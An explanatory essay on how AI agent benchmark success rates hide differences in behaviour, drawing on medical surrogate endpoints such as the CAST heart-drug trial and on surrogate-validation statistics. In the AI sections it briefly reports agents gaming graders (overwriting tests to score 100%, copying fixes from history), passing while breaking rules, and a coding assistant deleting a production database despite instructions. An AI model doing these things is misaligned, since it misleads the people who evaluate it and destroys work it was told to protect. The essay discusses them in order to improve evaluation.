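# When aggregate success rates conceal what agents are actually doing

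## What a success rate records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a system that completes a task over many steps, using tools or a body. A coding agent reads a bug report and edits the program; a customer-service agent looks up a booking and changes it; a robot arm picks up a cup. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to check each result. They usually publish the success rate, the share of attempts that passed the check. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how these scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment.

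A success rate averages attempts that can differ in kind. An agent that finds the cause of a bug and fixes it passes, as does one that copies the fix from the project's version history. Medicine has had a similar problem with measures used in place of survival. One group of heart-rhythm drugs suppressed irregular beats as intended, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who didn't.

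### From an attempt to a mark

A benchmark task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. The agent that attempts it usually consists of a language model, which produces text, and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and feedback. A score measures the two together, and the same model can do noticeably better in a different scaffold. A trajectory is the full record, in order, of what the agent saw, wrote and did during one attempt. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) splits the trajectories of coding agents into three kinds of step: thoughts, actions such as running a command, and the results of those actions.

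When an attempt ends, a grader marks it as passed or failed. The grader may be a set of software tests, a comparison of a database with its expected contents, or a judge model, which is a language or vision model that scores the trajectory. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by telling the customer that the flight is booked. The agent could say this without having booked the flight, so a database grader checks whether the reservation exists.

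The arithmetic is simple. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, write it with a 1 for each pass and a 0 for each fail. If an agent tries each of T tasks K times, then:

p(t) = passes on task t ÷ K

success rate = (p(1) + p(2) + … + p(T)) ÷ T

An average success rate hides how consistent an agent is. An agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the other half scores 50%, and so does an agent that passes every task half the time. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them with a consistency score, the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. The first agent gets a 1 and the second gets a 0. Inconsistent results are common in practice. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on tasks drawn from scientific software, found both a success and a failure within the first three attempts for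 28.0% of its pairings of model and task. Evaluators can easily restore this information by publishing the success rate for each task, but it is harder to recover what is lost when the grader reduces a whole trajectory to a 1 or a 0.

### What the agent did, what the grader checked, what the evaluator wanted

For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might read two files, edit one and submit without running anything. The grader runs a dozen tests, and they pass. The evaluator wants a program that keeps working for the people who use it. The success rate records only the test result, not what the agent did or what the evaluator wanted.

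The target outcome is what the evaluator ultimately cares about. An outcome measure is a score based only on the state at the end of an attempt, such as whether the tests pass. A process measure is a score based on how the agent carried out the attempt, such as whether it tested its own edit or asked the customer to confirm before charging a card.

The word "outcome" can mislead when applied to benchmarks, because in medicine it means what matters in itself. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the US medical research agency, defines a clinical outcome by how a person "feels, functions or survives". A surrogate endpoint is a measure that a trial uses instead, because researchers expect it to predict the benefit or harm. By these definitions, a benchmark's outcome measure is a surrogate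 endpoint. It is quicker and cheaper to obtain than months of watching a program in use, but somebody still has to show that it predicts what happens in use.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) identify two conditions for inferring an agent's ability from its score. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark targets. Outcome validity holds when a pass from the grader means the agent did the task. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven.

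A success rate can conceal behaviour in two ways. The first is mismarking, where a grader passes an attempt that failed or fails one that succeeded. The second is pooling, where every mark is right but the passes, or the fails, include different kinds of attempts. A better grader fixes mismarking but not pooling.

### Mismarking

τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated shop and airline customers, includes requests that the agent ought to refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. After a proper refusal the database should look the same as before, so an unchanged database earns a pass. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning nothing but empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, managed 35%. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, the tests sat in a password-protected archive whose contents an agent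 could overwrite without the password. By swapping in a test that always passes, an agent could score 100% without solving anything.

Graders also fail good work. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer use, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section had broken because real websites had changed their layout. Zhu and colleagues calculate that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 percentage points. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. When they dropped those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent passed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…. The model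 later scored 95%, but the engineers had also moved it to a less restrictive scaffold, so grading errors account for only some of the gain.

Whether a pass or fail grade is wrong can depend on whose goal counts. On a later version of τ-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, used it to book the flight, and failed the task. Anthropic's engineers regard the result as a better solution for the customer, but the airline might disagree.

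### Pooling

Even if the grader makes no mistakes, agents that behave differently can have similar success rates. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares agents that carry out tasks on websites, and the success rates of the smaller ones cluster between 34% and 37%. Among these, UI-TARS was good at finding the right item but poor at completing the action on it. Fara took the fewest steps of the small agents and gathered the least information of any agent in the study. A developer who wanted to improve the two would start in different places, but couldn't tell that from their success rates.

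*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, found that in 663 of 1,294 successful runs (51%), the agent strayed from the path or got caught in a loop of useless steps. Much of this may be harmless, since a wasted click takes only a second. A corrupt success, in which the agent passes by breaking a rule it was told to follow, is more serious.

The failures are at least as mixed as the successes. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, an agent that makes a small syntax error and an agent that deletes an entire branch of a project's code both count as failures. An agent that stops and asks for help would also score zero. Rabanser and colleagues cite a destructive failure outside benchmarks, in which the software company Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026)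 describes the general pattern, in which most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so the average failure is a poor guide to the worst.

Agents also do a good deal of competent work in some attempts that score zero. In the study by Majgaonkar and colleagues, coding agents found the right files in 72% to 81% of their failed attempts.

### Two agents at 60%

In a hypothetical example, two customer-service agents each attempt the same 100 tasks once. The grader checks only whether the database ends in the requested state, and its checks are always correct.

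| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, rules kept | 54 | 24 |
| Passed, rule broken | 6 | 36 |
| Failed, no harm | 40 | 30 |
| Failed, damage done | 0 | 10 |
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |

A buyer can infer from the shared 60% that either agent reaches the requested state in about six out of ten tasks like these, with a standard error of about five percentage points. A buyer who cares only about the end state may need no other information.

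The success rate does not show that A followed the rules in 90% of its passes and B in 40%, or that B did damage on 10% of tasks. More testing would not help. Running ten thousand tasks would cut the standard error to half a percentage point, but if the agents behaved as before, both would still score 60%.

Rabanser and colleagues measure risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a severe one. If each broken rule in a pass counts as minor and each damaging failure as severe, agent A has a risk of 0.06 × 0.25, or 0.015. Agent B has 46 violations with an average severity of about 0.41, so its risk is about 0.19, nearly thirteen times as high. This ratio depends on the choice of weights. Risk is also an average, so it can obscure a single disaster, which is why Rabanser and colleagues leave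 safety out of their overall reliability score. Agent A's record of no damage in 100 attempts doesn't prove that it is safe, because that record is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

This problem gets worse when a team uses the success rate to guide development. Suppose an update raises agent B's success rate from 60% to 66%. The agent might have followed the rules in all six extra passes or broken them in all six, and the published improvement would be the same.

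Whether B's 36 rule-breaking passes are grading mistakes depends on how the evaluator wrote the task. If the task is "rebook the passenger", the passes are marked correctly, and the success rate combines passes that followed the rules with passes that broke them. If it is "rebook the passenger within the airline's rules", the rule-breaking passes are marked wrongly, and the true rates are 54% and 24%. Evaluators who state more of their requirements in the task can treat more of these passes as grading mistakes and correct them, but only for requirements they thought of in advance.

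### Why evaluators use pass and fail anyway

The most obvious reason to use a software grader is that it is fast and cheap enough to run after every change to an agent, while having experts read trajectories is slow and expensive. Its results are also hard to dispute, because anyone with the same tests and the same submission should get the same mark, whereas two readers of a long trajectory can disagree about whether the agent was careful. The same check on the end state also works for agents built in completely different ways.

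*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), says automatic grading is scalable and consistent. But it warns that automation draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. It also says summary statistics are insufficient on their own, and advises evaluators to publish them and keep the full logs.

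Process measures can also be unfair. Anthropic's engineers found that checking for particular steps in a particular order was too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not foresee. Majgaonkar and colleagues similarly point out that a working code fix need not change the same lines as the reference fix. A grader that required changes to those lines would fail sound repairs that a binary test of the result would pass.

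A stronger form of this view is that "a win is a win", so an unforeseen shortcut that works is a sign of ability and evaluators should not prescribe the route. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the scaffold or environment. This is a strong objection in the case of the agent that copied its repair from the project's history, because a new bug would have no repair there to copy. It is much weaker in the case of an agent that took an odd route through a database but broke no rule and could take the same route tomorrow.

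## The heart-rhythm drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

Medical researchers can check a surrogate endpoint by running a trial large enough to count deaths. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the best-known trial of this kind, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987. It tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats help people live longer after a heart attack.

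### Why doctors treated the extra beats

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, ahead of the normal rhythm. Patients often don't notice them, but *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) puts the risk of cardiac death at almost four times as high in patients with this kind of arrhythmia. The main fear was sudden death, which killed over 400,000 people a year in the United States according to the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Earlier studies had also found that frequent extra beats predicted death regardless of how well the heart was pumping, according to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989). The beats therefore looked like a cause of death in their own right, so it seemed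 that a drug that stopped them would save lives.

Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, did stop them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for immediately life-threatening rhythms. It had also approved them for milder rhythms with symptoms, if the doctor thought the benefit outweighed the known risk of making the rhythm worse. Maloney, a cardiologist, writes that advertisements in medical journals played down this risk and that doctors came to use the drugs for benign extra beats too. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

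Nobody had shown that fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths. A pilot study begun in 1982 had compared four drugs with a placebo in about 500 patients, but it tested whether drugs could suppress the beats and was not designed to test survival.

### A trial in which the surrogate had already succeeded

According to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients could join only if they had six or more extra heartbeats an hour on a portable monitor worn for at least 18 hours. Their hearts also had to be pumping out no more than 55% of the blood in the main pumping chamber with each beat, or no more than 40% if their heart attack was at least 90 days earlier.

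These patients then entered a run-in phase, in which doctors gave them the drugs openly and looked for one that worked. Patients went on to the main trial only if they tolerated a drug and it cut their extra beats by at least 80% and runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. The CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) says that 2,309 patients had entered the run-in by 30 March 1989, and that 1,727 of them (75%) had their extra beats suppressed and went on. The investigators assigned these patients at random to an active drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The comparison of encainide or flecainide with placebo included 1,455 patients, and the rest were in a comparison involving a third drug, moricizine.

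Everyone who received a drug in the main trial had therefore already shown the result doctors wanted on a heart monitor. If suppression had been the endpoint, the investigators could have stopped after the run-in and reported a 75% success rate. Instead, they followed the patients for an average of ten months and counted deaths.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (1989 report) | 730 | 725 |
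| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Patients (final count) | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

In the 1989 figures, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). They were 3.6 times as likely to have an arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The final count, from Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), works out to about one additional death for every 21 patients treated for ten months.

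The trial's safety board saw the figures in April 1989, and the investigators stopped both drugs that month. Moricizine looked no worse than placebo at that point, so they kept testing it in a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* recounts that they ended that trial early too, because patients had too many cardiac deaths in their first two weeks on the drug.

Doctors would have had trouble noticing the harm in ordinary practice. In *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991) followed 318 patients who survived the run-in but did not enter the main trial, mostly because the drugs had failed to suppress their extra beats or had caused adverse events. Of these, 8.5% died or needed resuscitation, against 4% of the trial's placebo patients. A doctor who saw only that patients with suppressed beats outlived the others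 might well have credited the drugs, but the placebo patients were no longer taking the drugs that had suppressed their beats. The 318 were older and had weaker hearts, and Wyse and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared patients who were similar in these respects. The patients who had responded well to the drugs did better mostly because they were healthier to begin with.

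It is still uncertain why the drugs killed people. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe one suggestion, that the drugs slowed the electrical signal that spreads through heart muscle. In a damaged heart, this signal can travel round a loop of tissue and return to where it began. If the tissue there has recovered from the last beat, the signal goes round again, and a fast and possibly fatal rhythm starts. Whether this can happen depends on a length:

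wavelength = speed of the signal × recovery time of the tissue

The signal can keep circling only if its wavelength is shorter than the loop. A drug that slows the signal shortens the wavelength, so loops that were once too small can now sustain a circling signal. On this account, a drug could remove most of the extra beats and make the remaining ones more dangerous.

A later trial called SWORD tested the obvious alternative, lengthening the recovery time, by giving d-sotalol to similar patients. Of those who took the drug, 5.0% died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

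CAST's result applies to a fairly narrow group, people who had few or no symptoms from their extra heartbeats after a heart attack. The investigators said they did not know whether it held for other patients, and the FDA kept the drugs approved for life-threatening rhythms.

### Why a surrogate can fail

The extra beats were correlated with a higher risk of death, but as Fleming and DeMets put it, "A correlate does not a surrogate make." A surrogate is useful in a trial only if a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the patient, which is a much stronger condition than correlation. When this condition fails so badly that the treatment does harm, as in CAST, statisticians call it the surrogate paradox. Fleming and DeMets classify the ways surrogates fail by causal path.

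In the simplest case, the surrogate isn't on the causal path to the outcome. Fleming gave an example in a talk included in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Pregnant women with HIV are less likely to pass on the virus if they have a high count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. Giving them a drug late in pregnancy to raise the count has no effect on transmission, because the count is only a marker of something else.

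A surrogate can also be on only one of several causal paths to the outcome. It will then make a treatment that acts only on that path look better than it is, and undervalue one that acts on the other paths. Researchers nearly made the second mistake with interferon gamma, a treatment for children whose immune cells cannot kill bacteria properly. They first planned a short trial that would measure bacterial killing in the laboratory, but before it began they decided to count serious infections instead. Infections fell by 70%, although bacterial killing did not detectably change. Maloney notes that beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack, apparently not by suppressing extra beats, so a trial that counted only extra beats could have missed their benefit.

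Finally, the treatment may affect the patient by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets think this is usually the most plausible explanation, and Fleming's talk gives CAST as an example. Another is sodium fluoride, a treatment for brittle bones. In a four-year trial of 202 women, it raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%. But the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group, and the researchers concluded that the new bone was denser but more fragile.

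The bypass is hard to guard against because a surrogate can be a real cause of the disease and still mislead. Fleming and DeMets describe a pooled analysis of 50 trials of early cholesterol treatments. Cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, as intended, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. They call their explanations of individual failures speculative, since even in hindsight nobody fully understands the causal paths.

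### Rosiglitazone and 546C88

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone is a less clear-cut case than CAST. US and European regulators approved it in 1999 and 2000 because short trials showed that it lowered blood sugar. People with diabetes are at high risk of heart disease, so doctors hoped that lower blood sugar would protect the heart. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results of RECORD, a later trial that followed 4,447 patients for about six years. Adding the drug to standard treatment did not reduce cardiovascular risk. More patients went into hospital with heart failure, and heart attacks may also have increased. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* (Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani, 2017) reports that the European Union withdrew the drug.

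Fluid retention, a known effect of this class of drugs that is unrelated to blood sugar, probably explains the heart failure. Unlike CAST, RECORD did not find a large rise in deaths. The drug did lower blood sugar, and the evidence on heart attacks was always weaker than the evidence on heart failure.

Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by severe infection. The experimental drug 546C88 blocks the body's production of nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels. Verghis, Blackwood and colleagues (2023) note in *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* that shock was significantly more likely to have resolved after 72 hours in patients who received the drug. But López, Lorente and colleagues (2004) reported in *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study* that it increased mortality in a trial of 797 patients in 124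 intensive care units, where the main endpoint was survival at 28 days. Cardiovascular causes accounted for a larger share of deaths in the treated group than in the placebo group, and multiple organ failure for a smaller share.

The disappearance of shock seems much closer to the target outcome than a count of extra heartbeats, because shock is what is killing the patient. The drug still did more harm than good within four weeks.

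### How far surrogates overstate the benefit

CAST and 546C88 are famous because they went so wrong, so we can't use them to judge how misleading surrogates usually are. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes* (Ciani, Buyse and colleagues, 2013) examined all the randomised trials that six leading medical journals published in 2005 and 2006. Trials whose main endpoint was a surrogate reported larger effects than trials whose main endpoint mattered directly to patients, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.46 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04).

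An odds ratio here compares the odds of a good result with and without the treatment. Suppose a treatment has an odds ratio of 1.20 in trials that measure what matters to patients. If odds ratios are 1.46 times as large in surrogate trials, comparable surrogate trials would report about 1.75. The confidence interval puts that figure between 1.26, which is hardly an exaggeration, and 2.45.

The 2022 article describes this as an overestimate of health benefits by more than 40%. That goes a bit further than the data, because the two groups of trials tested different treatments. Ciani and colleagues found that neither the risk of bias nor the other characteristics of the trials explained the gap, but part of it may be that surrogates are easier to change. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* points out that many factors affect how a patient feels or how long a patient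 survives, which dilutes the effect of any one treatment. A drug can have a real and large effect on blood sugar but a small one on survival, so it is a mistake to treat the first as a measure of the second.

A more direct test is to follow the same drugs from approval on a surrogate to later trials of outcomes that matter to patients. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* tried this and also found larger effects in the surrogate trials, but only three of the later trials measured such outcomes.

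Trial reports often give readers little help in judging a surrogate. In a review of 626 trials from the same two years, 107 used a surrogate as their main endpoint, and only about a third of those discussed whether it was valid.

### Composite endpoints

In CAST the surrogate and the target outcome were different measurements. A composite endpoint causes a different problem because it counts several kinds of event as one. For example, a trial might record whether each patient had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death, and count any of these as the same event. Heneghan and colleagues cite an analysis of 242 cardiovascular trials in which 47% reported a composite. Composites are attractive because more events allow a more precise estimate from the same number of patients.

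The DREAM trial tested whether rosiglitazone could prevent diabetes in people whose blood sugar was above normal but below the diabetic range. Its main endpoint was death or a diagnosis of diabetes, whichever came first. *Effect of rosiglitazone on the frequency of diabetes in patients* (2006) reports that 306 people on the drug (11.6%) had one of these events, against 686 on placebo (26.0%). The hazard ratio was 0.40, meaning that events occurred at 40% of the placebo group's rate.

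The drug cut "diabetes or death" by 60%. Nearly all of the difference was in diagnoses of diabetes, since few people in either group died, but a reader who saw only the combined figure might think the drug saved many lives. The drug group had 380 fewer events, and a drug that prevented 400 diagnoses but caused 20 deaths would have produced the same reduction.

The larger component was also nearly a surrogate. Doctors diagnose diabetes from blood sugar, which rosiglitazone lowers, so some people who avoided a diagnosis may have had a lower reading without being healthier in the long run. Fleming argued in his 2011 talk that a composite of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death is interpretable because each does irreversible damage, but becomes much harder to interpret when a symptomless finding is added.

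DREAM's composite did not include heart failure, which developed in fourteen people on rosiglitazone and two on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *Diabetes Reduction Assessment With Ramipril and Rosiglitazone Medication* (2010) also mentions a trend towards more cardiovascular events, though the investigators describe the rates as much the same in both groups. If the trial's figures are taken at face value, the drug prevented about 32 composite events, mostly diabetes diagnoses, for each extra case of heart failure. Some patients might accept that trade, but they would need both numbers to decide.

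Of these medical examples, the composite is the closest to a pooled success rate, because both give unlike events the same weight. The DREAM trial recorded deaths and diagnoses separately, so anyone could break down the total, which isn't possible with a benchmark that publishes only passes and fails.

### Surrogates that worked, and the cost of waiting

Blood pressure is the standard example of a good surrogate. Lowering it does not make patients feel better, but trials had amply shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes (Ellenberg, *Surrogate endpoints*, 1993). Regulators therefore accepted new blood-pressure drugs without asking each manufacturer to count strokes. Heneghan and colleagues still listed blood pressure as a well-established marker in 2017.

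Fleming and DeMets were more cautious. They trusted the evidence from programmes that started with diuretics, an old, cheap class of drug. One of these programmes had cut total deaths by 17% in people with mildly raised blood pressure. In 1996 two newer classes made up nearly half of treatment, at up to 30 times the price. No completed randomised trial had yet shown that either prevented heart attacks or deaths in people with high blood pressure but no heart disease. A surrogate that works for one class of drug may not work for another that acts differently, as later happened with cholesterol. Statins lowered both cholesterol and deaths, but adding the drug torcetrapib to a statin improved cholesterol levels further and increased deaths.

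Counting deaths, however, is slow and expensive. Fleming and DeMets calculate that a trial of finasteride to prevent prostate cancer might have needed more than 50,000 men to detect an effect on symptomatic disease or death. Using biopsies as the endpoint cut that number to about a third. But a positive biopsy often means little, since about 30% of men over 50 have a hidden prostate cancer and fewer than 3% die of one.

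Patients can also die while a trial is running. Ellenberg, writing when there was little effective treatment for AIDS, warned that waiting for survival data could deprive current patients of better drugs. She weighed this against the danger of adopting a drug because of early data and later finding that it doesn't help. The wait is not always long, though. In CAST, an average of ten months' follow-up in fewer than 1,500 patients was enough to show that two widely used drugs were killing people.

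Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates in small early trials to decide which treatments deserve a large one. They would then count deaths or symptoms in the large trial, unless the surrogate has already been rigorously validated. But surrogates can be misleading even in early trials. If the interferon researchers had kept to their original plan of measuring only bacterial killing, they would probably have dropped a treatment that prevented most of the children's serious infections.

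## How medicine tests a surrogate, and the same test applied to AI evaluations

Statisticians first tried to validate surrogates within a single trial by checking whether the surrogate accounted for the whole effect of the treatment. Later they began comparing many trials to see whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also helped patients most. AI developers can use this second method because they often make and test hundreds of changes to their products.

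### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, gave the first formal definition. A measure counts as a surrogate only if a test for an effect on that measure is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome. The main condition is then:

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Prentice's condition is that the outcome is independent of treatment given the surrogate. Two patients with the same surrogate reading face the same risk of death, even if one took the drug and the other a placebo. Prentice wrote the condition for the death rate at every moment of a trial, with S as the surrogate's whole history up to that moment. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, since otherwise a drug could change the surrogate with no consequence for the patient.

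A correlation meets only the requirement to predict. The main condition also rules out every route by which the drug could bypass the surrogate.

So a measure can be a surrogate for some treatments and not for others. In one of Prentice's examples, how much people smoke might be good enough to judge a campaign against smoking, but it would be useless for judging a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in smokers.

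The criterion is also hard to meet. Prentice discussed trials of breast-cancer screening in which researchers hoped to count advanced cancers instead of deaths. Their definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out hardly ever kill. It also has to be narrow enough that a woman with an advanced cancer faces the same risk of dying whether or not she attended screening. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet, and Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many measures would qualify.

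### A worked example of the surrogate paradox

This example uses invented numbers. Without treatment, 40% of patients have a suppressed symptom. Of these, 5% die, compared with 15% of the rest. A drug raises the share with a suppressed symptom to 80%, but it also raises every treated patient's risk of death by 8 percentage points through a mechanism unrelated to the symptom.

| | Untreated | Treated |
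|---|---|---|
| Symptom suppressed | 40% | 80% |
| Deaths if suppressed | 5% | 13% |
| Deaths if not suppressed | 15% | 23% |
| Deaths overall | 11% | 15% |

The overall figures are weighted averages:

untreated: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15% = 11%

treated: 0.8 × 13% + 0.2 × 23% = 15%

A researcher who knew the untreated death rates and the drug's effect on the symptom would expect 7% of treated patients to die (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%). The drug therefore appears to save four patients in every hundred, when it actually kills four.

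A researcher could not detect the problem from the correlation between symptom suppression and survival. In both the treated and untreated groups, the death rate is 10 percentage points lower among patients whose symptom is suppressed. If the researcher pools equal numbers of treated and untreated patients, 10.3% of those with a suppressed symptom die, compared with 17% of the rest.

Prentice's criterion exposes the problem, because among patients with the same suppressed symptom, 13% of those who take the drug die, compared with 5% of those who don't. But the researcher has to count deaths among treated patients to find this out, and by then the surrogate is no longer needed for that drug.

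A harmful bypass is one cause of the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two others. An unmeasured factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, or the drug may improve the surrogate in one set of patients and the outcome in a different set.

### From single patients to whole trials

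An unmeasured factor can also make Prentice's criterion reject a surrogate that gives the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, has an example in which the treatment acts on the outcome only through the surrogate, but a hidden trait U raises both:

S = Z + U

Y = S + U

Treatment (Z = 1 rather than 0) raises both the surrogate and the outcome by one, so the change in the surrogate exactly matches the treatment's effect on the outcome. But among patients with a surrogate of 3, an untreated patient has U = 3 and an outcome of 6, while a treated patient has U = 2 and an outcome of 5. The criterion fails because the outcome depends on treatment even when the surrogate is the same.

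The opposite mistake is also easy to make, because a violation can be too small to detect and still ruin the result. Chen used earlier signals, such as website visits, to estimate the effect of emails on purchases in a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The estimates were off by 24.9%, and the 95% confidence intervals covered the true value only 7.2% of the time. A diagnostic check flagged the problem in just 11% of random splits of the data.

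Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, write that Prentice's criteria matter as concepts but "have not led to convincing claims of surrogacy". They recommend checking the surrogate across trials as well as across patients. For each randomised trial, a researcher works out how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the outcome, which gives one point on a graph. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the surrogate in the next trial should predict the effect on the outcome. Trial-level association measures how close they lie:

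R² = 1 − (variance of outcome effects around the line ÷ total variance of outcome effects)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means that the line is no help at all.

Patient-level and trial-level results can differ widely, as they do in breast cancer. Some patients receive drug treatment before surgery, and some of them have no cancer left by the time of the operation. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with this complete response had recurrences and other such events at 44% of the rate of those without it. But the trial-level R² was 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so a treatment that produced more complete responses was hardly more likely to keep patients free of the disease.

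One reason is that patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, whatever the treatment. Another is that doctors may give stronger drugs after surgery to patients who still have cancer, which can cancel out the advantage of the treatment with more complete responses.

Another breast-cancer surrogate did much better. Buyse and colleagues looked at eight trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, with 21,480 patients in total. After they excluded one outlying trial, the effect on survival without recurrence predicted the effect on overall survival with an R² of 0.85. The surrogate also saves years, since it takes about six years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die and about thirteen for a fifth to die.

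A strong trial-level association may not last. In advanced colorectal cancer, time until the disease progressed predicted survival with an R² of 0.98 in an analysis of 10 trials, but only 0.46 in a later analysis of 22. To explain the drop, Buyse and colleagues point to the growing number of treatments available after the disease progresses.

### How large an improvement is large enough

It isn't obvious how high R² should be. Weir and Taylor (2022) note in *Informed decision‐making* that some bodies, including Germany's health-technology institute, have set fixed cut-offs, but Weir and Taylor think the context must matter too. The size of the effects certainly matters. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues point out that if treatments have only small average benefits, some drugs that improve the surrogate will do harm even when the correlation is strong. This is unlikely when the average benefits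 are large, even if the correlation is weak.

*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a more practical measure, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real benefit. To find it, a researcher fits a line to past trials and draws a band around the line that should contain a new trial's result 95% of the time. The threshold is the point where even the lower edge of the band shows a benefit.

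*Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) calculated this for 18 trials of blood-pressure drugs. Systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, must fall by 7.1 mmHg more than in the control group to predict fewer strokes. A drug that lowered it by 5 mmHg might still prevent strokes, but the surrogate alone would not justify saying so. For deaths from any cause, the paper could not find a threshold. The R² for systolic pressure and strokes was only 0.41, even though blood pressure is the usual example of a good surrogate.

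### Treating each change to an AI product as a trial

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, by Schultzberg (2026) of Spotify, applies these methods to products built on language models. It treats each change to a product, such as a new prompt or a different model, like a drug trial. The surrogate effect is the change in score on an offline evaluation, which the team runs before release. The outcome effect is the difference an A/B test would find between users randomly assigned the old version and those assigned the new one.

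The running example is a customer-support agent. A judge model scores whether each reply resolves the customer's problem within company rules. The outcome is whether the problem goes away, with no transfer to a human and no further contact within seven days.

Schultzberg separates four claims that a team might make when it calls an evaluation valid:

| Level | What the team compares | Typical evidence |
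|---|---|---|
| Output | Individual replies | The judge agrees with human graders |
| System | Different models | The benchmark ranks models as people do |
| User | Users in one experiment | The surrogate and outcome, measured on the same users |
| Trial | Changes to the product | Past effects on the score predict past effects in A/B tests |

Teams usually check the output and system levels. Prentice's criterion applies at the user level, but an offline evaluation can't naturally meet or fail it because it scores replies rather than measuring customers' outcomes. A decision to release a change without an A/B test depends on the trial level.

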